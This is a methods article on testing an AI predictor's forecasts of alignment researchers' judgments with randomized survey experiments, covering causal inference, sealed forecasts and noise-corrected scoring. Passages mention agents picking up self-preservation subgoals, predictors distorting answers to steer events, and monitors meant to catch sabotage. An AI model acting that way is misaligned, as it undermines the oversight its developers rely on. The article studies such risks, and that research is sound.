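# Testing predictions of expert judgment with randomized survey experiments

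## What is being predicted and why an experiment is needed

A randomized survey experiment is a survey in which researchers randomly choose what each respondent reads before answering. Social scientists use the method to measure how much an argument, a fact or a detail of a case changes people's opinions. It can also test a prediction about how a group of experts would answer a question after seeing a certain result. A researcher can show the result to randomly chosen members of the group, but not to the others, and compare the difference between the two sets of answers with the prediction.

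Here, an AI system forecasts the judgments of experts who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. Such forecasts have become interesting because some researchers want to build AI that predicts instead of acting, and because many questions about AI safety have no answer that anyone can look up or measure.

### The Scientist AI proposal

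*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest plan for an AI that only predicts. Bengio and colleagues worry about agency, which they treat as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent the more it combines intelligence with goals and with affordances, the range of actions open to it. They argue that a very capable agent would tend to pick up subgoals such as self-preservation whatever its original goal, because continuing to exist helps with almost any goal. Their alternative, the "Scientist AI", keeps the intelligence and restricts the goals and affordances. It consists of a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both carry explicit uncertainty. Its proposed uses are to speed up scientific work, to block risky actions by other AI systems,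 and to help researchers find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligence.

Bengio has since founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea. Canada is putting C$150 million into the project and Germany has announced €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later LawZero paper, gives the design a mathematical form. Its Predictor component estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. It starts from a prior $P_0$ (the probabilities before any data) and a dataset $D_n$ of $n$ examples. Given a context $x$ and a statement $y$, it outputs $Q(y \mid x)$, an estimate of the posterior $P_n(y \mid x)$, where $P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n)$ gives the probabilities updated on the data. Training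 never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone reads its answer, and the hope is that this leaves it no incentive to distort answers to influence events.

For forecasts about experts, the most important feature of LawZero's pipeline is how it handles text. Before training, it would rewrite most sources as records of what someone said. If a blog post contains the sentence "This method is safe", the pipeline would change it to "author A wrote that this method is safe". Whether the method is safe becomes a separate, hidden variable for the Predictor to estimate. The Predictor can then assign one probability to someone saying the method is safe and a different one to the method being safe.

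From here on, "the Predictor" means whichever AI system is predicting expert judgment, such as LawZero's component or an ordinary language model.

### Questions without an answer key

Suppose a company wants to use AI agents for its own research, with a second model reading everything the agents do and flagging suspicious behaviour. The company has to decide whether this monitoring method is adequate. The direct test would be to deploy a model that would try to cause serious harm and see whether the monitor catches it, but nobody can do that safely. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that researchers cannot measure the alignment of an advanced system directly. Instead, they measure proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can infer from them. This judgment is a "fuzzy"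 task, one without clear criteria for success.

Some questions are even harder to settle by measurement. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question conceptual if it has no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method for resolving it, but people can make progress on it by weighing arguments. Whether a person has free will fits this definition, but whether a compound causes cancer does not. Alignment research includes both kinds of question. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith separates research that people can check by experiment or formal proof from what he calls conceptual alignment research, and he is more optimistic about automating the first.

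If an AI puts 70% on "this monitoring method is adequate", no one can later mark the answer right or wrong. LawZero's argument does not solve this problem. Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that contested claims may have no truth value. They reply that "A asserts x" has a definite truth value whatever the status of $x$, and they limit their accuracy argument to claims that have one.

One way out is to predict what experts would say instead. A survey can answer a question such as "What would alignment researchers say about this method if they had read the new result?" The idea of using predicted human judgment in place of an answer is not new. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) wanted to automate judgments that people reach slowly, through analysis, research and discussion with collaborators. In a forum proposal,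 *alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions*, AI systems predict how people would review each step of a piece of work, so that people don't have to review every step themselves. More recently, Anthropic has tested models on TASTE, a benchmark for predicting which of several AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Human experts score 77%. Of the frontier models tested, only Anthropic's Fable 5 did better than chance, and only narrowly.

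In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio says he wants a system that people can query for what it believes, rather than what a human would say. Forecasting expert judgment gives up that goal and returns to predicting what a human would say, but people can check those predictions.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

A hypothetical case makes the differences visible. A research group has an unpublished result, R, about the monitoring method described above. The Predictor forecasts that showing R to alignment researchers will lower their mean probability that the method is adequate by 12 points, from 60% to 48%. (No published study appears to have put a test of this kind to alignment researchers, so the numbers are invented.)

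The first claim is that researchers currently answer 60% on average, which an ordinary survey can check. The second is that they would answer 48% on average after seeing R. This is a claim about counterfactual expert judgment, the answer that a stated group would give if they had seen material that they have not seen. The third is about whether the monitoring method itself would catch a dangerous model, which neither percentage can establish.

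Experts can be wrong for a long time. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. A perfect forecaster of physicists' opinions in 1880 would have correctly predicted broad belief in the aether, even though that belief was false. R might likewise change researchers' minds because it is rhetorically effective, whatever its merits.

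Experts also disagree with one another, so a prediction of "what experts would think" can be ambiguous. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) compared several ways of fitting a language model to the evaluations of nine experts. It reports that some experts were much harder to match than others, and advises against assuming one stable expert standard. In the ratings by Cooper and colleagues, four raters judged the same critique of an argument for approval voting. Their scores for strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, though their overall ratings stayed between 0.27 and 0.35. A forecast therefore has to name the group, the exact question and the statistic, because a claim like "Alignment researchers will be less confident" is too vague to be proved wrong.

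Some checks on a Predictor need no experts at all. *Latent Coherence* (2026) asks whether the probabilities of current language models obey the law of total probability,

$$P(X) = \sum_{z} P(z)\,P(X \mid z),$$

which says that a direct answer must match the answer built up from cases. Say the Predictor puts 70% on a fall of at least 10 points. Asked in pieces, it puts 50% on most respondents finding R's methods sound, 90% on the fall if they do, and 30% if they do not. The pieces add up to $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 60\%$, so something is wrong. But if they had added up to 70%, the Predictor could still have misjudged the researchers, consistently. Only their answers can show that.

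### Why readers and non-readers will not do

The easy way to get those answers is to wait until R is public, survey the field, and compare people who have read it with those who have not. This comparison can be wrong by any amount, in either direction.

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, half of them monitoring specialists, and the specialists start with a higher opinion of the method. Seeing R lowers any researcher's probability by exactly 12 points, as the Predictor predicted, and specialists are much more likely to have seen it.

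| | Monitoring specialists | Other alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 50 | 50 |
| Answer without R | 70% | 50% |
| Answer after reading R | 58% | 38% |
| Have read R on their own | 40 | 10 |

Of the 50 readers, 40 are specialists at 58% and 10 are non-specialists at 38%, for a mean of 54%. Of the 50 non-readers, 10 are specialists at 70% and 40 are non-specialists at 50%, also for a mean of 54%. The survey therefore shows no difference between readers and non-readers, which makes the Predictor's exactly correct prediction look badly wrong.

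Now suppose that the people who already doubt the method are the ones who seek out R, so that 10 specialists and 40 others have read it. Readers average 42% and non-readers 66%. The apparent effect is 24 points, twice the real one, and a Predictor that had forecast 24 would wrongly be judged accurate.

In this toy field, a careful analyst could correct the comparison by looking at specialists and non-specialists separately, since the gap within each group is 12 points. That works because the table records the one trait that matters. Real researchers read a paper because a colleague sent it, or because they suspected the method was flawed and wanted evidence for it. Those reasons are also related to their opinions, but are mostly unrecorded.

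The wording of the forecast can cause the same mistake. In the first version of the field, the answer to "What do researchers who have read R believe?" is 54%, but the answer to "What would researchers believe if someone gave them R?" is 48%. Statisticians write the second question with a "do" operator to show that somebody sets the condition instead of finding it already in place. Bengio and colleagues use the same notation for the effects of releasing a prediction. A Predictor that has learned only which opinions go with which reading habits could answer the first question well and the second badly.

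### Two potential answers and a coin

Each expert $i$ has two potential answers to the survey question. $Y_i(1)$ is the answer the expert would give after seeing R, and $Y_i(0)$ is the answer the same expert would give at the same time without seeing it. The effect of R on that expert is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. No one ever observes this effect, because each expert either sees R before answering or does not, so we observe only one of the two answers.

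Averages are more tractable. Let $D = 1$ for those who have seen R and $D = 0$ for the rest. The gap between the groups then splits into two parts:

$$E[Y \mid D{=}1] - E[Y \mid D{=}0] = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid D{=}1] + \big(E[Y(0) \mid D{=}1] - E[Y(0) \mid D{=}0]\big)$$

The first term is the effect of R on the people who saw it. The bracketed term is the difference that would have existed between the groups without R. In the first version of the field, the readers would have averaged 66% without R and the non-readers 54%, so the sum is $-12 + (66 - 54) = 0$.

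Random assignment makes the bracketed term zero. If a coin flip determines who sees R, seeing it is unrelated to specialty, prior suspicion or any other characteristic, recorded or not. The two groups then have the same expected $Y(0)$, and the people who saw R are a random sample of everyone. The difference in means is therefore an unbiased estimate of the treatment effect, the average change that R causes in the answers. With 25 specialists and 25 others in each group, the researcher would see 48% and 60%, as the Predictor forecast.

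The word "expected" matters in that argument because a single random assignment can still produce unbalanced groups. For example, coin flips might assign 28 specialists and 22 others to see R. The means are then 49.2% and 58.8%, and the estimated effect is 9.6 points even though nothing has gone wrong. Larger samples reduce these chance imbalances, but they may be hard to get because alignment research is a small field.

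The notation also assumes that one expert's answer does not depend on what another was shown, but researchers in a small field talk to each other. If someone who saw R mentions it to someone who did not, the second person's answer is no longer $Y(0)$, and the measured effect will usually shrink. The assumption is more plausible for a survey that is over in twenty minutes than for one that stays open for a month.

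The experiment also does not show which researchers changed their answers because of R. The mean would fall by 12 points if every researcher's answer fell by 12, or if one in five fell by 60 and the others ignored R. The two groups show how answers are distributed with and without R, but not what any particular researcher would have answered in the other group.

Experts who hear that an AI expects them to lose confidence may go along with the prediction or resist it. The researcher therefore records and locks the prediction before any expert sees the material, and keeps it hidden until the survey closes. This fits the Scientist AI design rather well. To guard against self-fulfilling prophecies, Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that people question the system on the assumption that its answer has no influence on the world, for instance because someone deletes it at once. Hiding the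 prediction makes that assumption true for the duration of the survey.

### Three ways to vary what experts see

Survey experiments have three main designs. An information treatment shows an argument, result or fact to a randomly chosen group of respondents, as in the running example, where half of the researchers read R. A vignette describes a hypothetical case and randomly varies one or more details. For example, some researchers might judge a monitor that caught 90% of planted sabotage attempts, while others judge an otherwise identical monitor that caught 99%. In a conjoint design, respondents judge profiles whose many features all vary at random, so one survey can estimate how much the catch rate, false-alarm rate, cost and choice of monitoring model each affect researchers' judgments.

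## Scoring a predicted change in expert opinion

All three designs produce an estimate of how much the material changed the experts' answers, and the researcher compares that estimate with the Predictor's forecast. Whether the comparison is fair depends mostly on what the researcher decided before the survey opened.

### What to settle before the survey

The forecast in the running example, that R will lower alignment researchers' mean answer by 12 points, leaves a lot open.

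"Alignment researchers" might mean everyone with at least two alignment papers in the past three years, or the safety staff of five AI companies, and the two groups could well react differently. The experimenter needs a membership rule, a list of the people who meet it, and a random draw from that list. If mostly sceptics reply, the experiment can still give a fair estimate of R's effect on the people who replied, but that estimate may not hold for the whole list, which the forecast was about.

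The researcher has to specify the exact text the experts will read and should give the Predictor the same version. A two-page summary of R with famous authors' names on it is a different treatment from forty anonymous pages. The researcher also has to decide whether the control group reads nothing or an unrelated text of the same length.

A forecast also needs to specify the exact wording of the survey question, its answer scale, and when the answers will be measured. R might lower the mean by 12 points right after people read it and by 5 points two weeks later. Someone whose forecast didn't specify the time of measurement could claim success in either case.

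Once these details are in place, the Predictor makes its forecast and the researcher seals it, either by depositing it in a public registry that stamps the date or by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can later check against the forecast but that does not reveal it. A forecast as short as "−12" needs a long random string attached before it is hashed. Otherwise an expert could hash a few hundred likely numbers and see which one matches. The sealed file should also contain the model version, the scoring formula and the rules for excluding respondents, because choosing among reasonable formulas afterwards can make a failed forecast look successful. The registry should list every forecast the developer seals, so that a developer can't seal forty and publish only the best five.

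### The LEAP dispute

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute corrected a report that had confused two quantities of this kind. The institute runs LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys more than 300 experts about AI progress. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each as the best match. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After readers objected, the institute wrote instead that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

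A forecaster's probability for an event can be very different from the share of experts she predicts will say it happened. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it does not. On average, she expects a share of $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.15 = 30\%$. If the institute scores her by squared error, 30% is her best answer. If it scores her by absolute error, her best answer is the median, 15%. Nobody could recover her 20% from either answer without knowing the rest of her reasoning.

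It was reasonable for the institute to ask about the panel, because in 2030 it can count the panelists' choices, while people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. That is also the reason to forecast expert judgment. But asking about a panel makes the question harder. This one ran to more than three pages with its scenarios, and at least one respondent later said that he had misread it.

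The forecast of 48% in the running example can be misread in the same way. It is a mean of stated probabilities, not the share of researchers who would call the method adequate. If every researcher answered exactly 48%, none of them would think the method was more likely than not to be adequate.

### Levels, changes, spreads and individuals

Even with the wording fixed, a Predictor can forecast several different things about the same experiment.

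| Forecast of | Example |
|---|---|
| A level | Researchers who read R will answer 48% on average |
| An average change | R will lower the mean answer by 12 points |
| A spread of answers | A quarter of those who read R will answer below 30% |
| One person's answer | A particular researcher will answer 35% after reading R |

A Predictor can get the level right without understanding R. Alignment researchers publish papers, posts and survey answers, and a language model may have trained on many of them. Suppose that experts' average answers vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 25 points, while the effects of new results have a standard deviation of only 5 points and are unrelated to the starting positions. If a Predictor reproduced every published position and ignored the new material, its predicted levels would correlate at $25/\sqrt{25^2 + 5^2} = 0.98$ with the answers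 of people who had read that material, even though it forecast zero change on every question.

Simulations that predict opinions more accurately can even predict changes in opinion less accurately. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compares language-model simulations of cross-national experiments with the real results. Relative to a baseline, simulations that came closer to individual people's answers had larger errors in the average treatment effect. So a developer who picks a prompt because it reproduces known opinions may get worse predictions of how opinions change.

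A change is the difference between two levels, so errors in opposite directions add up. Suppose the Predictor forecasts 62% without R and 46% with it, when the true means are 60% and 48%. Its errors average zero, but its predicted change is −16 points instead of −12. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the general case, in which a model's answers are too high by $\delta/2$ in one group and too low by $\delta/2$ in an equally large group. The average error is then zero, but the difference between the groups is off by $\delta$. If the Predictor is instead 10 points too high in both groups, the errors cancel and its predicted change is exactly right.

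A forecast of one person's answers can be checked only in part. If the coin flip gives R to a researcher, her answer tests the forecast of what she would say after reading it, but not the forecast of her change, because she gives only one of her two potential answers. Individual answers also seem hard to predict. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) examines 68 survey questions for which a language model predicted each respondent's answer. Combining those predictions with the human answers at full weight should make the survey estimates more precise, but it did so for only 10 of the questions. On average it increased the variance from 0.110 to 0.123, because the predictions were so weakly related to individual respondents' answers.

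The average change is therefore the main thing to score.

### Subtracting the noise

Suppose 100 researchers take part, 50 in each group, and the means are 60% without R and 53% with it. The estimated effect is $t = -7$. If the answers within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the estimate is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{15^2}{50} + \frac{15^2}{50}} = 3.$$

The prediction was $p = -12$, which missed the estimate by 5 points, so the squared error is 25. On average, squared error overstates how wrong a prediction is, because the estimate itself is partly due to chance in how people were assigned to groups. Even a perfect forecast would typically miss the estimate by about 3 points.

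Let $\tau$ be the true effect and write $t = \tau + e$, where the error $e$ has mean zero and variance $s^2$. Then

$$(p - t)^2 = (p - \tau)^2 - 2(p - \tau)e + e^2.$$

Over many repetitions of the experiment, the middle term averages zero and the last term averages $s^2$. So

$$E\big[(p - t)^2\big] = (p - \tau)^2 + s^2,$$

and $(p - t)^2 - s^2$ is an unbiased estimate of the true squared error.

The middle term vanishes only because $p$ cannot depend on $e$, which is a mathematical reason to seal the prediction. Someone who saw the data first and copied $t$ would get a corrected error of $0 - 9 = -9$, better than a perfect forecaster would get on average. The correction accounts only for random error. A demand effect, where respondents change their answers because they guess what the researcher wants, shifts $t$, and subtracting $s^2$ does not remove that shift.

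For the example, the corrected error is $25 - 9 = 16$. This needs something to compare it with, and the obvious candidate is a forecast of no change, which gets $(0 + 7)^2 - 9 = 40$. The skill of the prediction is the share of the baseline's error that it removes:

$$1 - \frac{16}{40} = 0.6.$$

A skill of 1 means the forecast was perfect, 0 means it did no better than forecasting no change, and a negative skill means it did worse. Without the correction, the skill would have been $1 - 25/49 = 0.49$.

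Corrected errors can be negative for honest forecasts too. An estimate of −11 would have given $1 - 9 = -8$. Rounding such values up to zero would bring the bias back when the researcher averages over questions, even though no true squared error is negative.

Weather forecasters have the same problem, because the measurements they use to check forecasts contain errors. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) describes a class of scores that Ferro proposed in 2017 to correct for these errors. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) uses these scores where two reference datasets differ on past weather. It scores forecasts against each dataset while treating the other as the truth.

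### Why one question settles little

Despite the skill of 0.6, the experiment barely distinguishes the Predictor from someone who forecast no change. The midpoint between the two forecasts, −12 and 0, is −6, so the Predictor's forecast is closer if the true effect is below −6. The estimate is −7, only one point below the midpoint, with a standard error of 3. If the true effect was −5, which is compatible with the data, "no change" was the better forecast. The Predictor's advantage in score is $40 - 16 = 24$, with a standard error of $2|p|s = 72$.

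The remedy is to pool many questions. With 36 questions like this one, the standard error of the average advantage falls from 72 to 12, and an average advantage of 24 would be two standard errors above zero. Real questions differ from one another, which adds variation, so 36 is optimistic. To get a single skill from $K$ questions, the researcher adds up the errors before dividing:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[(p_k - t_k)^2 - s_k^2\big]}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[t_k^2 - s_k^2\big]}$$

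Averaging the 36 separate skills would be a mistake, because on a question where R-like material has almost no effect, the denominator is close to zero and the skill can take almost any value.

Errors on questions with different answer scales must be put in a common unit before they can be compared. The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where people forecast the results of studies, divides each forecast by the baseline standard deviation of the outcome. It ranks users by average error only if they have made at least 10 numeric forecasts with known results, across at least 5 studies.

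### Correlation, slope and the noise ceiling

Once there are many questions, people often report the correlation between predicted and estimated effects. It can be perfect for a Predictor whose forecasts are useless as they stand. Here are four questions, with the noise left out:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted effect | −12 | −6 | +3 | +9 |
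| True effect | −4 | −2 | +1 | +3 |

The correlation is 1 because every prediction is three times the true effect. But the mean squared error is 30, compared with 7.5 for predicting no change, so the skill is −3.

The calibration slope reveals this. It is the slope of the line that best fits the effects plotted against the predictions, and here it is 1/3. If the slope is 1 and the line passes through zero, the predictions are the right size on average. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme.

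A Predictor with a high correlation but a bad slope is still useful, because researchers can shrink its forecasts. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) simulates a version of this problem in which a language model's answers are on a different scale from human answers. The raw model answers gave an average effect of about 0.75 when the true effect was 0.30. A calibration function that translated model answers into human ones recovered the true effect almost exactly, provided the method's assumptions held. In a test of the Predictor, researchers have to estimate the shrinking factor from earlier questions and include it in the sealed file.

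Correlation also depends on whether questions are worded positively or negatively. Asking whether the method is *inadequate*, rather than adequate, would reverse the sign of both the predicted and the estimated effect. Rewording half the questions this way can change the correlation a great deal, even though the Predictor has done nothing different, but it leaves the squared error unchanged.

Noise also limits how high the correlation can go. Suppose true effects vary across questions with a standard deviation of 4 points and every estimate has a standard error of 3. The estimates then have a standard deviation of 5, and even a Predictor that knew every true effect would reach a correlation of only

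$$\sqrt{\frac{4^2}{4^2 + 3^2}} = 0.8.$$

The noise ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach given how unstable the experts' own answers are. If the ceiling is 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.6 suggests a correlation with the true effects of about 0.75 (0.6 divided by 0.8). *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) makes a similar correction for companies that want to know whether improvements on offline tests of an AI product predict improvements for its users. Both quantities are noisy estimates in that case, so the method subtracts the known noise from their variances before computing the correlation.

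Noise in a person's answers also limits how accurately a single answer can be forecast. If researchers answer the same question twice and their two answers differ with a standard deviation of 10 points, each answer contains about 7 points of noise ($10/\sqrt{2}$), and no Predictor could get its typical error on a single answer below that. On TASTE, a model that predicted the majority view could score higher than a typical individual expert, so the human experts' percentage of agreement is not a ceiling.

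### Scoring a whole distribution

So far the Predictor has given a single number. It could also give a probability, such as a 70% chance that R lowers the mean by at least 10 points, or a full distribution. The scoring rule must then give the Predictor its best expected score when it reports what it believes.

Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. Suppose the Predictor's score is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it believes 70% and reports 70%, its expected score is $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$. If it reports 100%, its expected score is 0.7, so this score rewards exaggeration. A squared penalty fixes this. Reporting 70% then has an expected penalty of $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$, which is lower than the 0.3 expected from reporting 100%.

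Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules. If $S(f, y)$ is the penalty for forecasting the distribution $f$ when the outcome is $y$, the rule is proper when no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the distribution $g$ that the outcomes really come from:

$$E_{y \sim g}[S(g, y)] \le E_{y \sim g}[S(f, y)] \quad \text{for every } f.$$

A common choice for numerical answers is the continuous ranked probability score,

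$$\text{CRPS}(f, y) = E|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X - X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. It can tell apart two forecasts with the same mean. Suppose that half the researchers who read R answer 30% and half answer 66%, for a mean of 48%. A Predictor that forecast 48% for everyone gets an average penalty of 18. One that forecast the even split gets $18 - 9 = 9$. Nobody could do better than 9 without knowing which researcher would give which answer, so 9 is the noise ceiling here.

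Noise causes more trouble when the Predictor gives a distribution for the effect itself. Suppose it believes the effect is around −12, with a standard deviation of 4. The estimates have an extra error of 3, so they will scatter around −12 with a standard deviation of 5. A Predictor that exaggerates its uncertainty and reports 5 will score better against those estimates than one that honestly reports 4. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) describes this general tendency of noisy data to favour forecasts that are too spread out. Its solution is to add the known noise to each forecast before scoring it, so that the honest 4 becomes 5 and the honest forecast scores best.

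That still does not make scores comparable between a question that 40 experts answered and one that 400 answered. To compare them, the researcher needs a score whose expected value equals the noise-free score, such as the corrected squared error.

### Comparing the Predictor with one more expert

When experts disagree a lot, it can be hard to tell whether a given error is good or bad. Another approach is to ask whether the Predictor represents the group better than a member of the group does. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) give a statistical test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They designed it for annotation, where people label or rate items, but experts answering survey questions do much the same thing.

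The test leaves out one expert at a time and compares both that expert and the model with the remaining experts. For example, four researchers might answer 30, 45, 50 and 55 after reading R, when a Predictor had forecast 48. If the researcher who answered 30 is left out, the typical distance (root mean square) from the other three answers is 20.4 for her and 4.5 for the Predictor, so the Predictor wins. It also wins against the researchers who answered 50 and 55, but loses narrowly to the one who answered 45, whose distance is 10.8 compared with the Predictor's 11.2.

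Repeating this over many questions gives, for each expert $j$, the share of questions on which the model is at least as close to the others as expert $j$ is ($\rho_j^f$), and the share on which expert $j$ is at least as close as the model ($\rho_j^h$). The model beats expert $j$ if $\rho_j^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho_j^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model being cheaper. The model passes if it beats at least half the experts after a correction for running several tests at once. Calderon and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers, and recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The average of the $\rho_j^f$ values, which they call the average advantage probability, is meant for comparing models.

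Passing is a weaker result than it may seem. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a model can lose to an expert more often than it wins and still count as beating that expert. The comparison also favours answers close to the average. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model would have an advantage probability of 1 if it always gave the mean answer. Individual experts are rarely that close to the mean.

*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) reports a simpler comparison with the same logic. Fifty people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise each compared two AI-generated research reports, with five people on each of 10 pairs. A language-model judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The 95% interval for the judge ran from 54% to 80%, so ten pairs were too few to show that it agrees with experts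 more often than another expert does.

Ties can inflate the advantage probability when people agree little more often than chance. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) had 288 online participants choose the better of two arguments for banning single-use plastics. Their language-model judge had an advantage probability of 0.841, although pairs of humans agreed only 56% of the time. If the judge and the humans were all flipping coins, the judge would tie with the left-out person half the time, which counts as a win, and would win at least half of the remaining cases by luck, giving an advantage probability of at least 0.75.

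*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the test for surveys in which different people answer different questions. It repeatedly draws three human answers per question, replaces one with the model's answer, and checks how much agreement among the three falls. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by no more than about 10%. In the paper's simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2. Agreement among alignment researchers may well be that low on some conceptual questions.

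A bigger problem for the running example is that these tests compare answers, and the experiment shows each expert's answer but not how much that expert's opinion changed. A Predictor could pass among the researchers who read R just by knowing what people like them usually think. The tests are useful for forecasts of levels and of individual answers, but they cannot replace the score for the average change.

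### From thirty questions to the next one

A company that wants to rely on the Predictor cares about its accuracy on questions that nobody will ask experts. How well the test results apply to those questions depends on how the researcher chose the tested questions and how many there were.

Suppose the researcher defines a failure in advance, say a prediction more than 5 points from the true effect, then tests 30 randomly drawn questions and finds no failures. If the failure rate among all the questions is $f$, the chance of this is $(1 - f)^{30}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives

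$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095.$$

If the Predictor has no failures in 30 questions, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 10% of such questions. (A quick approximation of this bound is 3 divided by the number of questions.) With one failure in 30, the bound rises to about 15%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 questions without a failure.

The formula does not include the number of experts. Asking 3,000 experts instead of 300 makes each estimate more precise, but there are still only 30 questions. Similarity between questions can reduce the number of independent observations further. If the 30 questions come from five papers, with six questions each, and the Predictor gets either all or none of a paper's questions right, the researcher has only five observations. Five successes out of five are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%.

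Noise also complicates the counting, because the researcher sees only an estimate of the true effect. With a standard error of 3 points, even a perfect Predictor would miss the estimate by more than 6 points on about one question in twenty, and probably at least once in 30 questions. A wide margin avoids such false alarms but misses some real failures. If the experiment detects only 80% of real failures, 30 clean results are still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 12%.

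The bound holds only if the questions are drawn at random. Suppose there are 200 possible questions and the Predictor would fail on 40 of them (20%). A researcher who picks 30 by hand will tend to choose clear results on familiar topics, and could easily pick all 30 from the other 160. The formula would then give a bound of 10%, half the true rate. Dropping questions afterwards because the results were "unclear" biases the bound in the same way. A safer procedure is to list all the eligible questions first, for instance one from every alignment paper published in a given half-year, then draw 30 by lottery and report every one.

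Even then, the bound covers only the questions on the list, and the most important questions are hard to include. A survey experiment works best with a result that fits on two pages and a question that an expert can answer in a few minutes. A company might most want to know what researchers would think after a month with a 200-page safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy), or after seeing an experiment that nobody has run yet. A perfect record on two-page results puts no bound on how often the Predictor would fail on these harder questions.

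## Information treatments that show experts an argument or a result

The standard test for a result that does fit on two pages is an information treatment. Economists often use such experiments to study how people form expectations about inflation or house prices. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021; final version 2023) reviews what the field had learned about running them. Much of its advice also applies to showing alignment researchers R, the unpublished result about a monitoring method.

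### From the first answer to the follow-up

At the start of the survey, each researcher states a prior belief, here the probability that the monitoring method is adequate. Without priors, opposite reactions can cancel out unnoticed. Haaland and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which people learned where they stood in the income distribution. Some had guessed too high and others too low, so they reacted to the correct figure in opposite ways and the average effect was small.

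Adjusting for priors also makes the estimate more precise. With 50 researchers in each group and a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the effect was 3 points. If priors correlate at 0.8 with the later answers, adjusting for the priors reduces the unexplained standard deviation to $15\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 9$ points and the standard error to 1.8. Getting the same precision without priors would take about 139 researchers per group.

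The drawback of asking for priors is that a researcher who has just typed "60%" may repeat it to look consistent, or may realise that the survey is measuring whether R changes her mind. Haaland and colleagues cite two studies, one on recession expectations and one on political attitudes, in which asking for priors made little difference to the estimated effects. Neither study was about experts judging technical work, so an experimenter could ask only a random half of the sample for priors and check whether R's effect is the same in both halves.

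After recording priors, the researcher randomly assigns the experts to groups. The researcher can pair experts with similar priors and flip a coin within each pair, which prevents much of the chance imbalance that a separate flip for each expert would allow.

One group then reads the material, which Haaland and colleagues recommend keeping short and neutral in tone. Its appearance also matters. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) gave people with management experience an expert's report on the ethics of an AI system. One version was from a sociologist, in plain words and the Arial font. The other was from a physicist, made the same statements in mathematical notation and looked like a scientific paper. Compared with the plain version, the scientific-looking one lowered recommendations to adopt the system by a further 0.21 standard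 deviations when the report was critical, and raised them by a further 0.27 when it was favourable.

A comprehension check shows whether people understood the material. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) collected 900 responses from people in the United States who read articles about AI and answered nine questions on them. They excluded everyone with fewer than seven correct answers, which left 815.

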